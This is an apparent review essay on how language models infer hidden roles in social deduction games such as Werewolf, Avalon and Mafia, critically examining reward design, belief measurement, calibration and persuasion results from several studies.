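In the Among Us experiment, crewmates who could already identify the imposter lost that ability when further training rewarded them mainly for winning. In a 2026 study of reinforcement fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on six hidden-role games to look for a wider pattern. Models rewarded only for winning did not reliably win more often, while models rewarded for naming hidden roles got better at naming them. Zhang and colleagues did not measure role accuracy in the win-only runs, so the evidence that models learn little about roles from being rewarded for wins is indirect. Avalon's Assassin is a partial exception.

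### Six games, one reward

The six games differ in where evidence about roles comes from. In Werewolf and One Night Werewolf, it comes mostly from accusations and votes. In Avalon and Secret Hitler, it comes from formal procedures. In Secret Hitler, for example, players elect governments that pass policies, while a hidden fascist team tries to take control. In Spyfall, players question one another to find the one person who doesn't know the group's location. In Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, players use clues to find a murderer among the investigators.

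Zhang and colleagues trained one player in each game and filled the other seats with language models that never changed. They dealt the trained player different roles so it could not specialise in one. The player earned 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise, so its average reward was its win rate.

| Game | Average win rate during training | Win rate at the end | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
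| Werewolf | not given | 0.38 | peaked at 0.88 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | close to the starting rate | no lasting rise |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | started at 0.23 |
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | highest win rate overall |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | mostly flat |
| Deception | 0.48 | 0.50 | peaked at 0.75 |

The researchers consider Secret Hitler the clearest success and suggest that its elections and policies give the model better evidence to learn from. But the model's final win rate there was almost the same as its average, so it may have won often because its side usually wins that game. In Avalon, the model had its lowest average win rate, but the rate rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Most of that rise must have come late, since the average stayed close to the starting value.

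The peaks are weak evidence that the models briefly learned something. Outside Avalon, every peak and final value in the table is a multiple of 1/8, allowing for rounding, as would be expected if each point averaged eight games. In that case, a player with a constant 50% chance of winning would score 0.88 or more at about one point in 28. The changing roles also add noise, because a batch with more favourable roles will score higher even if the model has learned nothing.

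### Why a win is a weak lesson

Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for fine-tuning language models. The model plays a group of games, and the algorithm compares each game's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

With three wins in eight games, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each win gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each loss about −0.77. The algorithm then makes everything the player wrote in the winning games more likely and everything it wrote in the losing games less likely.

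Rewarding only wins gives every remark and vote in a game the same credit, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a Villager votes for a Werewolf half the time, and the village wins 50 per cent of games when that vote is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. The Villager will have voted wrongly in 0.4/(0.5 + 0.4), or 44 per cent, of the village's wins, and training will reinforce those votes. It will have voted correctly in 45 per cent of the losses, and training will discourage those votes. Over enough games, training still favours correct votes, but the difference is small and easily hidden by noise. Rewarding each vote according to whether it was correct would avoid these errors.

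Longer games make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns, in which a mistake on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct moves after it.

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine-player Werewolf. Their method trains a model on moves labelled good or bad. In one version, they labelled every move by the winning side good and every move by the losing side bad. In the other, they judged each move separately. For instance, a villager's vote against a werewolf counted as good, and a speech that got its speaker voted out usually counted as bad. The 14-billion-parameter model won 49.6 per cent of its games before this training, 54.5 per cent after training on separately judged moves, and 45.8 per cent after training on wins and losses, so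 learning from results alone seems to have made it worse.

### Two studies where training on wins helped

Other researchers have raised win rates by rewarding results, but haven't shown that the models got better at inferring roles. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one small model, Qwen3-4B, play every seat in Werewolf. Players on the winning side earned 1 and those on the losing side earned 0, with a quarter taken off the reward of anyone eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent when the trained model played them.

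Werewolves don't need to infer roles, so this improvement isn't evidence of role inference. For villagers, Jiang and colleagues report that 51 per cent of those who survived to the end recognised deception, compared with 34 per cent of those eliminated earlier. This suggests that recognising deception is associated with survival. It doesn't show that training improved recognition, because that would require measuring recognition before and after training.

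The model also had guidance beyond the reward for winning. Jiang and colleagues first trained it on games played by human experts. During self-play, they had GPT-5 check every turn and gave no reward for turns that were unnatural, badly formatted or without any reasoning. They also stopped training when the model's output began to deteriorate. Without these measures, training easily failed. When both sides play Werewolf badly, one side still wins, so a reward for winning reinforces that side's bad play.

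*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded two sizes of Qwen2.5 for winning Who's the Spy, a game in which players describe a secret word and vote on who was given a different one. Over 100 test rounds against Gemini-2.5-Flash, success rose from 2 to 33 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 25 to 37 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The smaller model's gain is too large to be chance, but the model started at 2 per cent, so it may have been failing at something more basic than finding the spy, such as following the rules. The larger model's gain is less than twice its standard error, and the same model reached 33 per cent after training only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden roles. Lyu and colleagues did not measure how well either model identified the spy, so the results don't separate role inference from a general improvement at games.

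### The Assassin

In a further Avalon experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the trained player in one role throughout and still rewarded only wins. Results were erratic for an ordinary Resistance member, an ordinary spy and Merlin, but the Assassin's win rate rose clearly and kept rising.

The Assassin might be different because, under the rules, the result after three successful missions depends only on whether the Assassin correctly guesses who Merlin is. Rewarding a win therefore also rewards a correct belief about one player's role, and the reward arrives immediately after the guess. Merlin gets no such feedback, since a Merlin who steers the team well may still lose because of another player's vote or because the Assassin makes a lucky guess.

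As the Assassin improved, its messages became much shorter. It often gave only brief agreement during discussions and missions, and left the only decision that mattered until the end. Its improvement therefore did not come from writing longer reasoning.

This is the study's best evidence that rewarding wins can teach role inference, but the researchers measured the Assassin's wins, not the accuracy of its guesses. The Assassin can also win through failed missions, and a spy who agrees with everyone may be harder to catch. It would help to know how often the trained Assassin correctly named Merlin after three successful missions, since a random guess would be right one time in three.

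Even an accurate Assassin might have learned a narrow skill. A fixed language model played Merlin, so the Assassin could have learned that model's particular tells. Or it may have found simple cues in votes and proposals, like those Chuchro's classifier used. Using such cues would still count as role inference, but they might not work against a different Merlin.

### Rewarding role predictions

Zhang and colleagues next trained models to infer roles from transcripts without playing the game. Each model received part of a game's transcript and had to identify every player's team in Avalon or the werewolves in Werewolf. The program compared the answer with the true roles and rewarded accuracy.

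| Model | Avalon, before | Avalon, after | Werewolf, before | Werewolf, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no finished run | no finished run | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The paper describes its Avalon curve for DeepSeek-7B as a placeholder until a stable run finishes, so the curve isn't evidence. The paper also lists Llama-3.1-8B among the models studied but reports results for DeepSeek-7B instead.

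All nine finished comparisons show an improvement. In Avalon, however, some of the improvement could come from learning how many players are good. In a five-player game, a model that calls everyone good is right 60 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B finished well above that level, but the other models finished only about 10 points above it. This shortcut helps less in Werewolf, because the model has to identify the werewolves. Four separate Werewolf runs also improved, by 14.8, 17.4, 20.2 and 35.7 percentage points, so the effect does not depend on a single run.

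Zhang and colleagues also checked one run of Qwen2.5-7B at different points in the game. The Avalon figures below are the share of teams the model identified correctly. The Werewolf figures are F1 scores, which fall when the model misses a werewolf or accuses a villager. If there are two werewolves and the model names one werewolf and one villager, the score is 0.5.

| Point in the game | Before training | After training |
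|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model did worse as the game went on, although it had more evidence. After training, it did much better late in the game than at the start. A model that had only learned the usual number of werewolves would have improved about equally at every stage, so this pattern suggests training taught it to use the evidence. The result comes from a single run, though, and the later days include only games that lasted that long.

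These experiments show that researchers can train role inference by supplying the correct roles. They don't show that play produces it, because the model never had to learn on its own that knowing the roles was useful. According to the abstract, training improved predictions of other players' decisions, but the results on reading other players cover only roles and teams. None of them tests whether a model can infer what another player believes.

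#### Better votes without better role predictions

Ye and colleagues compared the two sources of improvement more directly, using 51 human games held out of training. Qwen2.5-72B identified players' teams correctly 63.9 per cent of the time. After training on games in which expert players had recorded their reasoning and role guesses, it reached 79.3 per cent, slightly above the human players' 76.1 per cent. Further training on moves from games against other models left its accuracy on teams about the same, at 78.4 per cent, and its F1 score for werewolves unchanged at 0.734.

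The model's votes did improve, from 71.1 to 73.8 per cent correct, though it also abstained less often, which could explain part of the improvement. Training through play therefore seems to have improved how the model used its beliefs about roles, but not the beliefs themselves. This training already used more information than wins and losses, since it labelled moves separately.

#### A reward for correct conclusions

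*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) added a direct belief reward to seven-player Werewolf. Before speaking, the model being trained, Qwen2.5-72B, had to list the evidence for each guess about a player's role. The reward was +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers also deleted evidence from the record and had a smaller model guess again. The trained model lost part of its reward if deleting the evidence it had cited didn't affect the smaller model's guess, or if deleting other evidence did.

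After this training, the village won 52 per cent of its games against werewolves played by the untrained model, up from 24 per cent. Each win rate comes from 50 games, and the difference is about three standard errors. The model's accuracy at naming roles rose from 22.4 to 32.6 per cent. The latent-strategy method of Xu, Gu and colleagues taught the same model what kinds of statement to make. With that training, it named roles with 27.6 per cent accuracy and won 34 per cent of its games as the village.

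The belief reward was accompanied by better inference and more wins, but 32.6 per cent accuracy at naming roles is still low. The game has three ordinary villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a guardian. If all six other players count, a villager who answers "villager" for everyone scores 33 per cent, and any other player who does this scores 50 per cent. The village's win rate more than doubled while its members remained poor at naming roles, so some of the improvement probably came from better arguments or better voting.

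The two kinds of reward differ less when winning depends on making a correct inference. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains models with a spy game in which several copies of a model do the same task, such as summarising a document, but one copy receives an input with important parts missing. The players then read one another's work and vote on who had the incomplete input. A correct vote earns 1 whatever the others do, while a separate reward favours writers who attract less suspicion. Like the Assassin, a voter makes a single guess that is scored as right or wrong. The guess is simpler than in Werewolf, since the voter mostly has to find the worst piece of writing.

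### Training models to sway votes

Zhang and colleagues also ran two experiments on influence. In One Night Werewolf, they trained the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the werewolf team. The Minion chose another player as a target and earned its reward when the others voted for that target rather than the Werewolf.

In Avalon, the trained model wrote a single message about a proposed team. The other players voted once before seeing the message and again after reading it. The reward depended mostly on whether the second vote had the result the task required, with a bonus for votes that had changed in that direction.

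The table gives the gains between the first and last 20 steps of training, which appear to be in percentage points.

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes that spared the Werewolf | Werewolf team's win rate | Avalon votes with the required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
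| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

Every model improved at both tasks, and the gains in Avalon varied less between models. The ranking of models as Minion is unreliable, because different runs of one model varied almost as much as the different models did. When the researchers repeated the Minion experiment four times with Qwen2.5-7B, votes for the target rose by 7.0, 10.9, 16.5 and 26.3 points.

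Votes for the target could also rise without any persuasion, because the Minion chose its own target and could learn to name whoever already looked guilty. The share of votes that spared the Werewolf is harder to raise this way, and it grew by less than 4 points for three of the five models.

The Avalon experiment gives better evidence of influence because it compares votes before and after the message. Some players might change their vote just because they are asked to vote again, and a neutral message would show how many. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained speaker may succeed through evidence, confidence, repetition or a weakness of the models listening. As with the speaking reward in Among Us, the speaker did not need second-order beliefs to succeed.

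Trying to influence other players can hurt a team whose members are wrong about roles. In an experiment without training, the researchers prompted the good side in Werewolf to keep explicit beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. With Qwen3-4B, planning influence alone cut the win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, while doing both raised it to 34 per cent. Doing both gave the highest win rate for each of the five models, although the gain for GLM-4-9B was only 3 points.

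### Training a whole team

Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined these rewards in complete games. One model played every member of a team, with each copy seeing only what its role allowed. It earned rewards for accurate role beliefs, for getting others to vote as it intended, and for useful events such as exiling a werewolf. It lost reward for invalid answers and for revealing secret information in public. The researchers recorded wins but did not reward them directly.

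Win rates rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1 in six-player Werewolf, from 0.10 to at least 0.95 in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 0.65–0.75 in Avalon. The role-inference score in six-player Werewolf also rose, from about 0.05 to 0.70.

These gains are far larger than those from the win-only runs, but the comparison is not a fair test of the two rewards. The village wins Werewolf by exiling the werewolves, so rewarding each exile is close to rewarding a win. The researchers also trained a whole team here, but only a single player in the win-only runs. They mention that rewarding wins was unstable in preliminary runs but give no figures. Training a whole team on wins alone, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the belief reward contributed.

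#### Who rated the games?

The study also reports blind ratings of complete games on a five-point scale. Overall quality rose from 1.43 for the untrained model to 2.52 for the trained one, and the quality of role inference rose from 1.35 to 2.25. Ratings of how human the play seemed rose less, from 1.64 to 2.00, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues say that all 178 ratings came from invited human participants, who gave informed consent. But in the same section they refer to a "scalable evaluator" and repeat the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, in case the evaluator's overlap with that opponent had affected the scores. Their methods also mention an "evaluator model family", so a language model, probably Qwen3.7-Plus or a related model, seems to have supplied at least some of the ratings.

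The scalable evaluation covered 74 pairs of games, which accounts for 148 of the 178 ratings and leaves 30. If the automated evaluator rated all the pairs, people rated only 15 games by each version of the model, and the significance tests, which used the 74 pairs, involved no human judgement. It is unclear from the methods whether this was the case, so the ratings cannot count as evidence that people noticed the improvement.

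#### Nine unfamiliar opponents

To find out whether the trained village had only learned to beat its training opponent, the researchers tested it against werewolves played by nine other models, in 100 games each. Its win rate was lowest against Kimi-K2.5, at 72 per cent, and highest against Qwen3-4B, at 96 per cent. It won 94 per cent of games against Qwen3.7-Max, so its success was not limited to small models. The researchers give no figures for the untrained village against the same nine models, so it is hard to say how much of this success came from training.

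Across the nine opponents, the village's F1 score for identifying werewolves ranged from 0.523 to 0.643 and correlated strongly with the win rate, at about 0.91. How often others followed a player's intended vote correlated less with the win rate, at about 0.49. Nine opponents is a small sample, and a werewolf that hides badly would raise both role accuracy and wins. Still, the figures fit the idea that this village won partly by working out who the werewolves were.

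The trained model may have won without judging anything the werewolves did. Every villager was a copy of it and every werewolf was some other model, so the villagers could have recognised one another by their writing style, much as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates recognised one another by their silence, and voted out whoever sounded different. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the trained players could be repetitive and mechanical. Recognising style would work against any unfamiliar opponent, so winning against nine of them does not rule it out. Style would no longer reveal a player's team if the trained model also played some of the werewolves and other models played some of the villagers.

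## How accurate are the beliefs language models state during play?

Researchers can measure players' beliefs by pausing the game after a message and asking each player whom they suspect. The game program records each player's role, so it can score these stated beliefs immediately. Wins are harder to interpret when the villagers are all the same model, because they might win by recognising their own writing style rather than by working out who the werewolves are. Some models' stated suspicions are well calibrated, while others score below a player who guesses from the number of cards of each role.

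### Asking without disturbing the game

Asking a player to rank suspects might change how it plays afterwards. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) avoids this in seven-player Mafia by copying each agent's conversation after every public message and questioning the copy. The playing agent never sees the questions or answers. The questions cover each player's role, the agent's confidence, its ranking of suspects, its planned move, and who it thinks trusts or suspects it. The program checks the last of these, a second-order belief, against what the other agents report at the same moment.

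The researchers searched 113,794 messages in the agents' histories for leaked questions and found none. They also ran 120 games with the questions and 120 without, and the Mafia won 84 games with them and 89 without. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 15 percentage points fewer Mafia wins with the questions to 7 points more, so this comparison alone could not rule out a moderate effect, though the use of copies makes one unlikely.

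The models' answers can be unstable. The researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments and compared the answers in pairs. The top suspect differed in 30 of 40 pairs from introductions, 12 of 20 from the night, and none of the 30 from discussions and votes. Nine moments is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a player who must name a suspect before anyone has done anything can only guess.

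### What to compare a belief with

Stated beliefs can be scored against the true roles, but a player who weighs the evidence perfectly can still suspect the wrong person. A base-rate guess, which uses only the number of cards of each role, sets the minimum accuracy to expect. The posterior probability of each role, computed from the public record, shows how much more a player could have inferred.

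Xu, Meng and colleagues, in *CSP4SDG* (2026), compute such a posterior from game records. A language model first turns each event or remark into a constraint. Hard constraints, such as a mission with a fail card, delete every assignment of roles that contradicts them. Each remaining assignment a gets a score:

score(a) = wᵏ × (1 + h)

Here k is the number of players' outright claims that are true under a, w is a large weight, and h is the sum of small weights for the vaguer suspicions and votes that fit a. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a probability.

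In the five-player example from the start, a failed mission by B and C leaves five possible pairs of spies, three of which include B. If D then says that B is a spy and w = 10, those three pairs each score 10 and the other two each score 1, so B's probability of being a spy rises from 3/5 to 30/32, or 0.94. The formula gives D's claim the same weight even for pairs that include D, who would then have a reason to lie, so the result is a useful benchmark but not what an ideal reasoner would believe.

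The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to a player's exact role. The first three rows are from games with dialogue, and the last is from records of six-player Avalon games that include only missions and votes.

| Games and viewpoint | Reported random baseline | Language model alone | Hard constraints only | All constraints | Language model shown the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
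| Avalon, public information | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Mafia, public information | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mafia, a mafioso's view | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Avalon without dialogue, public information | not given | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

In the games with dialogue, the language model did worse than random guessing. Weak inference can't fully explain this, because a mafioso in these games already knows every role, and the model still scored 0.59 from that position. In Avalon, it scored only 0.19 even with the computed posterior in its prompt. Much of the failure must come from trouble converting the information in the prompt into a table of probabilities.

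Some of the computed posterior's scores also depend less on inference than they appear to. With all constraints, it scored 0.65 from Merlin's view, against a reported random baseline of 0.40. But Merlin in a six-player game starts out knowing their own role and who the two evil players are, though not which evil role each holds. Guessing the rest from the role counts gives (1 + 1 + 5/3)/6 = 0.61, so nearly all of Merlin's apparent accuracy comes from what Merlin is told at the start.

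### Confidence

A player is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the guesses they make with 80 per cent confidence are right. Karpov and colleagues collected 722 role guesses that non-Mafia players made with at least 80 per cent confidence in 30 Mafia games, played in Russian by a DeepSeek model. The players were heavily overconfident, with an average confidence of 89.6 per cent and an accuracy of 61.4 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, in 74 games, the figures were 86.5 and 49.0 per cent. Some of these errors would do little harm in a vote, since calling the Doctor an ordinary villager counts as wrong even though both are on the same side.

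The DeepSeek agents learned something as the game went on. In the opening round they answered "unknown" 91.6 per cent of the time and identified 1.5 per cent of the mafiosi. By the second round they identified 62.5 per cent. But this measure doesn't count false accusations, so an agent that called everyone a mafioso would score 100 per cent.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports a better result with Among Us. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers more than 8,700 games and 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models state their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, and the crewmates' answers, pooled across models, were well calibrated. Pooling can mask overconfidence in some models when others are too cautious. The crewmates also had better evidence, because a program that checked statements before anyone heard them cut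 the crewmates' invented claims from 26.3 to 7.8 per cent. Newer models may well be better calibrated, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show it.

In AmongUs-X, a model's rating as a crewmate, which depends only on wins, correlated at 0.81 with how well it detected imposters. Among open models, detection also improved with size. So wins can be a fair guide to role inference when researchers compare many models over thousands of games, even though a single win is weak evidence.

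### Beliefs about other players' beliefs

Unlike roles, which are fixed after the deal, players' suspicions can change with every message. Karpov and colleagues checked 5,301 predictions about whether another player suspected the agent against that player's own report. DeepSeek agents predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other players reported it only 420 times, so at most 38 per cent of the agents' predictions of suspicion were right. An agent that always assumed nobody suspected it would have been right 92 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also overpredicted suspicion, predicting it 1.62 times as often as players reported it, compared with 2.63 times for DeepSeek.

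Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A player counted as suspicious only if they labelled the agent a mafioso with at least 50 per cent confidence, so a player with vague doubts who answered "unknown" counted as neutral. The pairs also include mafiosi, who know that the villagers they accuse are innocent. A villager who thinks such an accusation is sincere will predict suspicion that the mafioso doesn't report when asked privately. That villager has been deceived about another player's belief, which is a different mistake from general nervousness. Separate figures for Mafia and non-Mafia observers would show how common this mistake is.

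### How an accusation changes belief

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues measured how models react when one player casts suspicion on another. They had language models play 200 seven-player Werewolf games and picked out 1,224 messages that voiced suspicion or made a direct accusation. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the messages, and its labels matched human labels on 144 of 150 sampled messages. The researchers then showed 40 open-weight model configurations (1 to 120 billion parameters) the game as a surviving villager had seen it. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), then read the message and stated how far each rating should move.

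Before the message, models in every size group rated true werewolves as more suspicious than true villagers. The average gap was 0.80 for models of up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 for those above 10 billion, on a scale six points wide. A direct accusation then raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a werewolf. It also lowered suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 for villagers and 0.34 for werewolves.

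To judge these shifts, we need to know what a careful observer would do. Suppose all seven players are alive and two are werewolves. An accusing villager picks a werewolf half the time, while a werewolf accuses only innocent players, at random. Bayes' rule then gives a villager watching the exchange these probabilities:

| Chance that the accuser is a werewolf, before | The same, after | Chance that the accused is a werewolf, before | The same, after |
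|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

An accusation should make other players more suspicious of the accused if they trust the accuser, and less suspicious if they distrust the accuser, because werewolves protect each other. In either case, it should do little to change how much they trust the accuser.

When models trusted the accuser, the accused's rating rose by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that models accept accusations without considering that the accuser may be lying. However, the observer can't see the accuser's team, so even a perfect reasoner who trusted two accusers equally would respond to them about equally, unless their words revealed one as a werewolf.

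The responses to distrusted accusers are better evidence of a mistake. When a werewolf they already distrusted accused someone, models of up to 4 billion parameters became more suspicious of the accused (by 0.30) and less suspicious of the accuser (by 0.56). Models of 30 billion or more became less suspicious of the accused (by 0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (by 0.47). The larger models evidently took the source into account, but even they became less suspicious of a trusted accuser by 0.43, where the calculation gives almost no change.

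The models saw their earlier rating when they stated the shift, which may have anchored their answers. The study also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the improvement with size may continue beyond the sizes it tested.

### From belief to vote

Models usually vote for the player they say they suspect most. In the DeepSeek games of Karpov and colleagues, a voter's top suspect just before the vote matched the vote in 176 of 204 cases (86 per cent), compared with 23.5 per cent for a random choice. GPT-4o-mini's top suspect matched its vote in 452 of 456 cases (99 per cent). But in a smaller set of DeepSeek games, the two matched in only 28 of 47 cases (60 per cent).

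In one game, a player's stated beliefs seemed to differ depending on whether it was asked to label roles or rank suspects. Two mafiosi, Logan and Finley, criticised how a player called Gray had interpreted the first night. Another player, Bailey, then moved Gray to the top of its ranking of suspects but still labelled Gray a villager, with its confidence falling only from 80 to 75. Bailey voted for Gray, which was consistent with its ranking but not with its label. Gray had correctly labelled Logan a mafioso and thought Bailey a villager, yet voted for Bailey. Gray was eliminated with five votes.

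Even when a model's answer matches its vote, the belief may not have caused the vote, because the model may just be giving the same name twice. Another way to test this is to probe the model's internal activations.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* tests agents that are given beliefs from outside the model. In its nine-player Werewolf games, hand-written rules adjust each player's role probabilities after every event. Each adjustment depends on the kind of evidence, the role it points to and how credible the source seems. The agents all use the same DeepSeek model and can read a summary of these probabilities before acting.

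The village won 39.0 per cent of 200 games with the summary and 20.5 per cent without it, in games started from the same random seeds. Yet agents chose the summary's top suspect only about 21 per cent of the time. The village won 25.3 per cent of games when only its own side saw the summary, and 31.3 per cent when only the werewolves saw it. If the village gains more when only the werewolves see the summary, better information for villagers can't be the main reason the village wins more often.

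The beliefs were also only weakly informative. When only the village side had the summary, the top suspect was a werewolf 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent by chance, and true werewolves received an average probability only 0.043 higher than other players. The figure across all agents was 68.6 per cent, but that includes werewolves, who know their teammates. With beliefs this weak, ignoring the top suspect may be sensible. A stronger instruction to follow the top suspect raised agreement only from 25 to 28 per cent and did not improve results.

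Some of the gain may come from the choice of baseline. Agents without the summary still had a prompt written around beliefs, but the beliefs were missing, and nobody has compared these agents with ones whose prompt never mentions beliefs. The audit shows that the summary changed play, but not that agents reasoned better about roles.

### Moving the inference outside the model

Rahimirad and colleagues went further with GRAIL, their Avalon agent, in which the language model neither computes the final beliefs nor chooses the actions. The language model rates each player as more suspicious, less suspicious or unchanged, and the program converts that rating into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5 that the player is evil, with β close to zero early in the game. A probabilistic model combines this starting probability with the record of teams, votes and missions. A fixed rule then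 approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil.

GRAIL's 67 per cent win rate against people is therefore mainly evidence about the probabilistic model, though the language model did contribute. In 13 five-round games against other agents, GRAIL's beliefs became confident and accurate by the third round when it used the chat, but only in the fourth or fifth when it didn't.

At least one language model can do this inference itself. In games between agents, the full-sized reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 won 71 per cent with no external model to help it. GRAIL's team won 75 per cent on average, a difference well within chance at 80 games each. But DeepSeek-R1 needed long chains of reasoning, and its smaller versions did much worse. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, won 40 per cent.

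These results also weaken a conclusion in *CSP4SDG*. Xu, Meng and colleagues tested five models on Avalon dialogue, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and all scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on public information. They concluded that the obstacle is conceptual and that stronger models won't remove it. But none of the five was a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that some stronger models can do much of the inference themselves. External inference makes smaller and faster models competitive, which matters when people are waiting for a reply.

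A player who has worked out the roles still has to persuade the others, and accurate beliefs held by only one player did not win many games. When Rahimirad and colleagues replaced one member of a four-player team of prompted agents with GRAIL, the team's win rate rose only from 20 to 23 per cent. It reached 43 per cent with two GRAIL players and 65 per cent with three.

### A player who wants to look guilty

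All these games have two sides, and if only one side has anything to hide, every sign of guilt points to that side. A model that has learned from human writing that evasive people are guilty could therefore find werewolves without considering what anyone knows or wants. *InMind* (2025) gives some support for this. It tested 11 models on Avalon and found that general-purpose models, even GPT-4o, often relied on players' wording and struggled to tie their reflections to the course of the game.

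In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) tested the objection by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote to exile them. The ten players were six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and the Jester. Everyone else loses if the Jester wins, so a Werewolf benefits when a Villager is exiled but must not help exile the Jester. The other players' prompts included a warning about this.

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played 20 games, with the same model in every seat. In half of the games, the Jester could read lessons from earlier games. Across the 60 games, the Jester won 55 per cent, the village 37 per cent and the Werewolves 8 per cent. GPT-4.1's Werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60 to 70 per cent of games. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another Villager, GPT-4.1's village won all 11 games, compared with 35 per cent of matching games with the Jester.

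The collapse in the village's win rate is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems. If a village always found the three guilty-looking players but couldn't tell the Jester from the two Werewolves, then, ignoring deaths at night, it would win only if it exiled both Werewolves before the Jester. That would happen one time in three, which is almost exactly how often GPT-4.1's village won. If the Jester imitates a Werewolf perfectly, even a village that thinks hard about everyone's motives may do no better.

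Each werewolf knows who the other is, so they know that any other suspicious-looking player is either innocent or the Jester. Joining a vote against that player is a serious gamble, so the werewolves' votes are the best evidence that the model followed suspicion without considering who would gain. The Jester always had the same name in the main games, which could have affected the result, but the rate rose to 93 per cent when Mittal shuffled the roles and ran about 30 more GPT-4.1 games with lessons available.

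Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 read finished transcripts and name everyone's role. It labelled the Jester correctly 25.1 per cent of the time. Mittal calls this chance because there are four roles, but only one player in ten is the Jester, so dealing out the role cards at random would identify the Jester about 10 per cent of the time. The transcripts may therefore have contained some clues to who the Jester was.

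DeepSeek-V3.1 showed signs of doing more than reading cues. As the Jester, it won 3 of 10 games without lessons and 7 of 10 with them. One lesson it wrote was to vote against someone other than the main suspect to look like a werewolf, but only after the main suspect had gone, because doing so earlier might look like a villager's move. This is explicit reasoning about what other players will conclude, but there were too few games to show that it produced the extra wins.

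The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might avoid these mistakes. AmongUs-X tested newer models, but only in a two-sided game. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from outside hidden-role games. Pairs of models tried to settle independently on the same answer, while the researchers varied what each model knew about the other's knowledge. Only frontier models succeeded, and most failures came from errors such as treating private knowledge as shared. Models can't succeed at this task by spotting signs of guilt, so the newest ones seem able to keep track of who knows what, at least with a partner who has no reason to mislead them.

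Researchers could repeat the Jester game with such models and use MafiaScope's method to ask a copy of each Werewolf, just before the vote, who the Jester is. The answers would show whether Werewolves who vote for the Jester have a wrong belief about who the Jester is or fail to act on a correct one.

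## Do models act on what they internally represent about other players?

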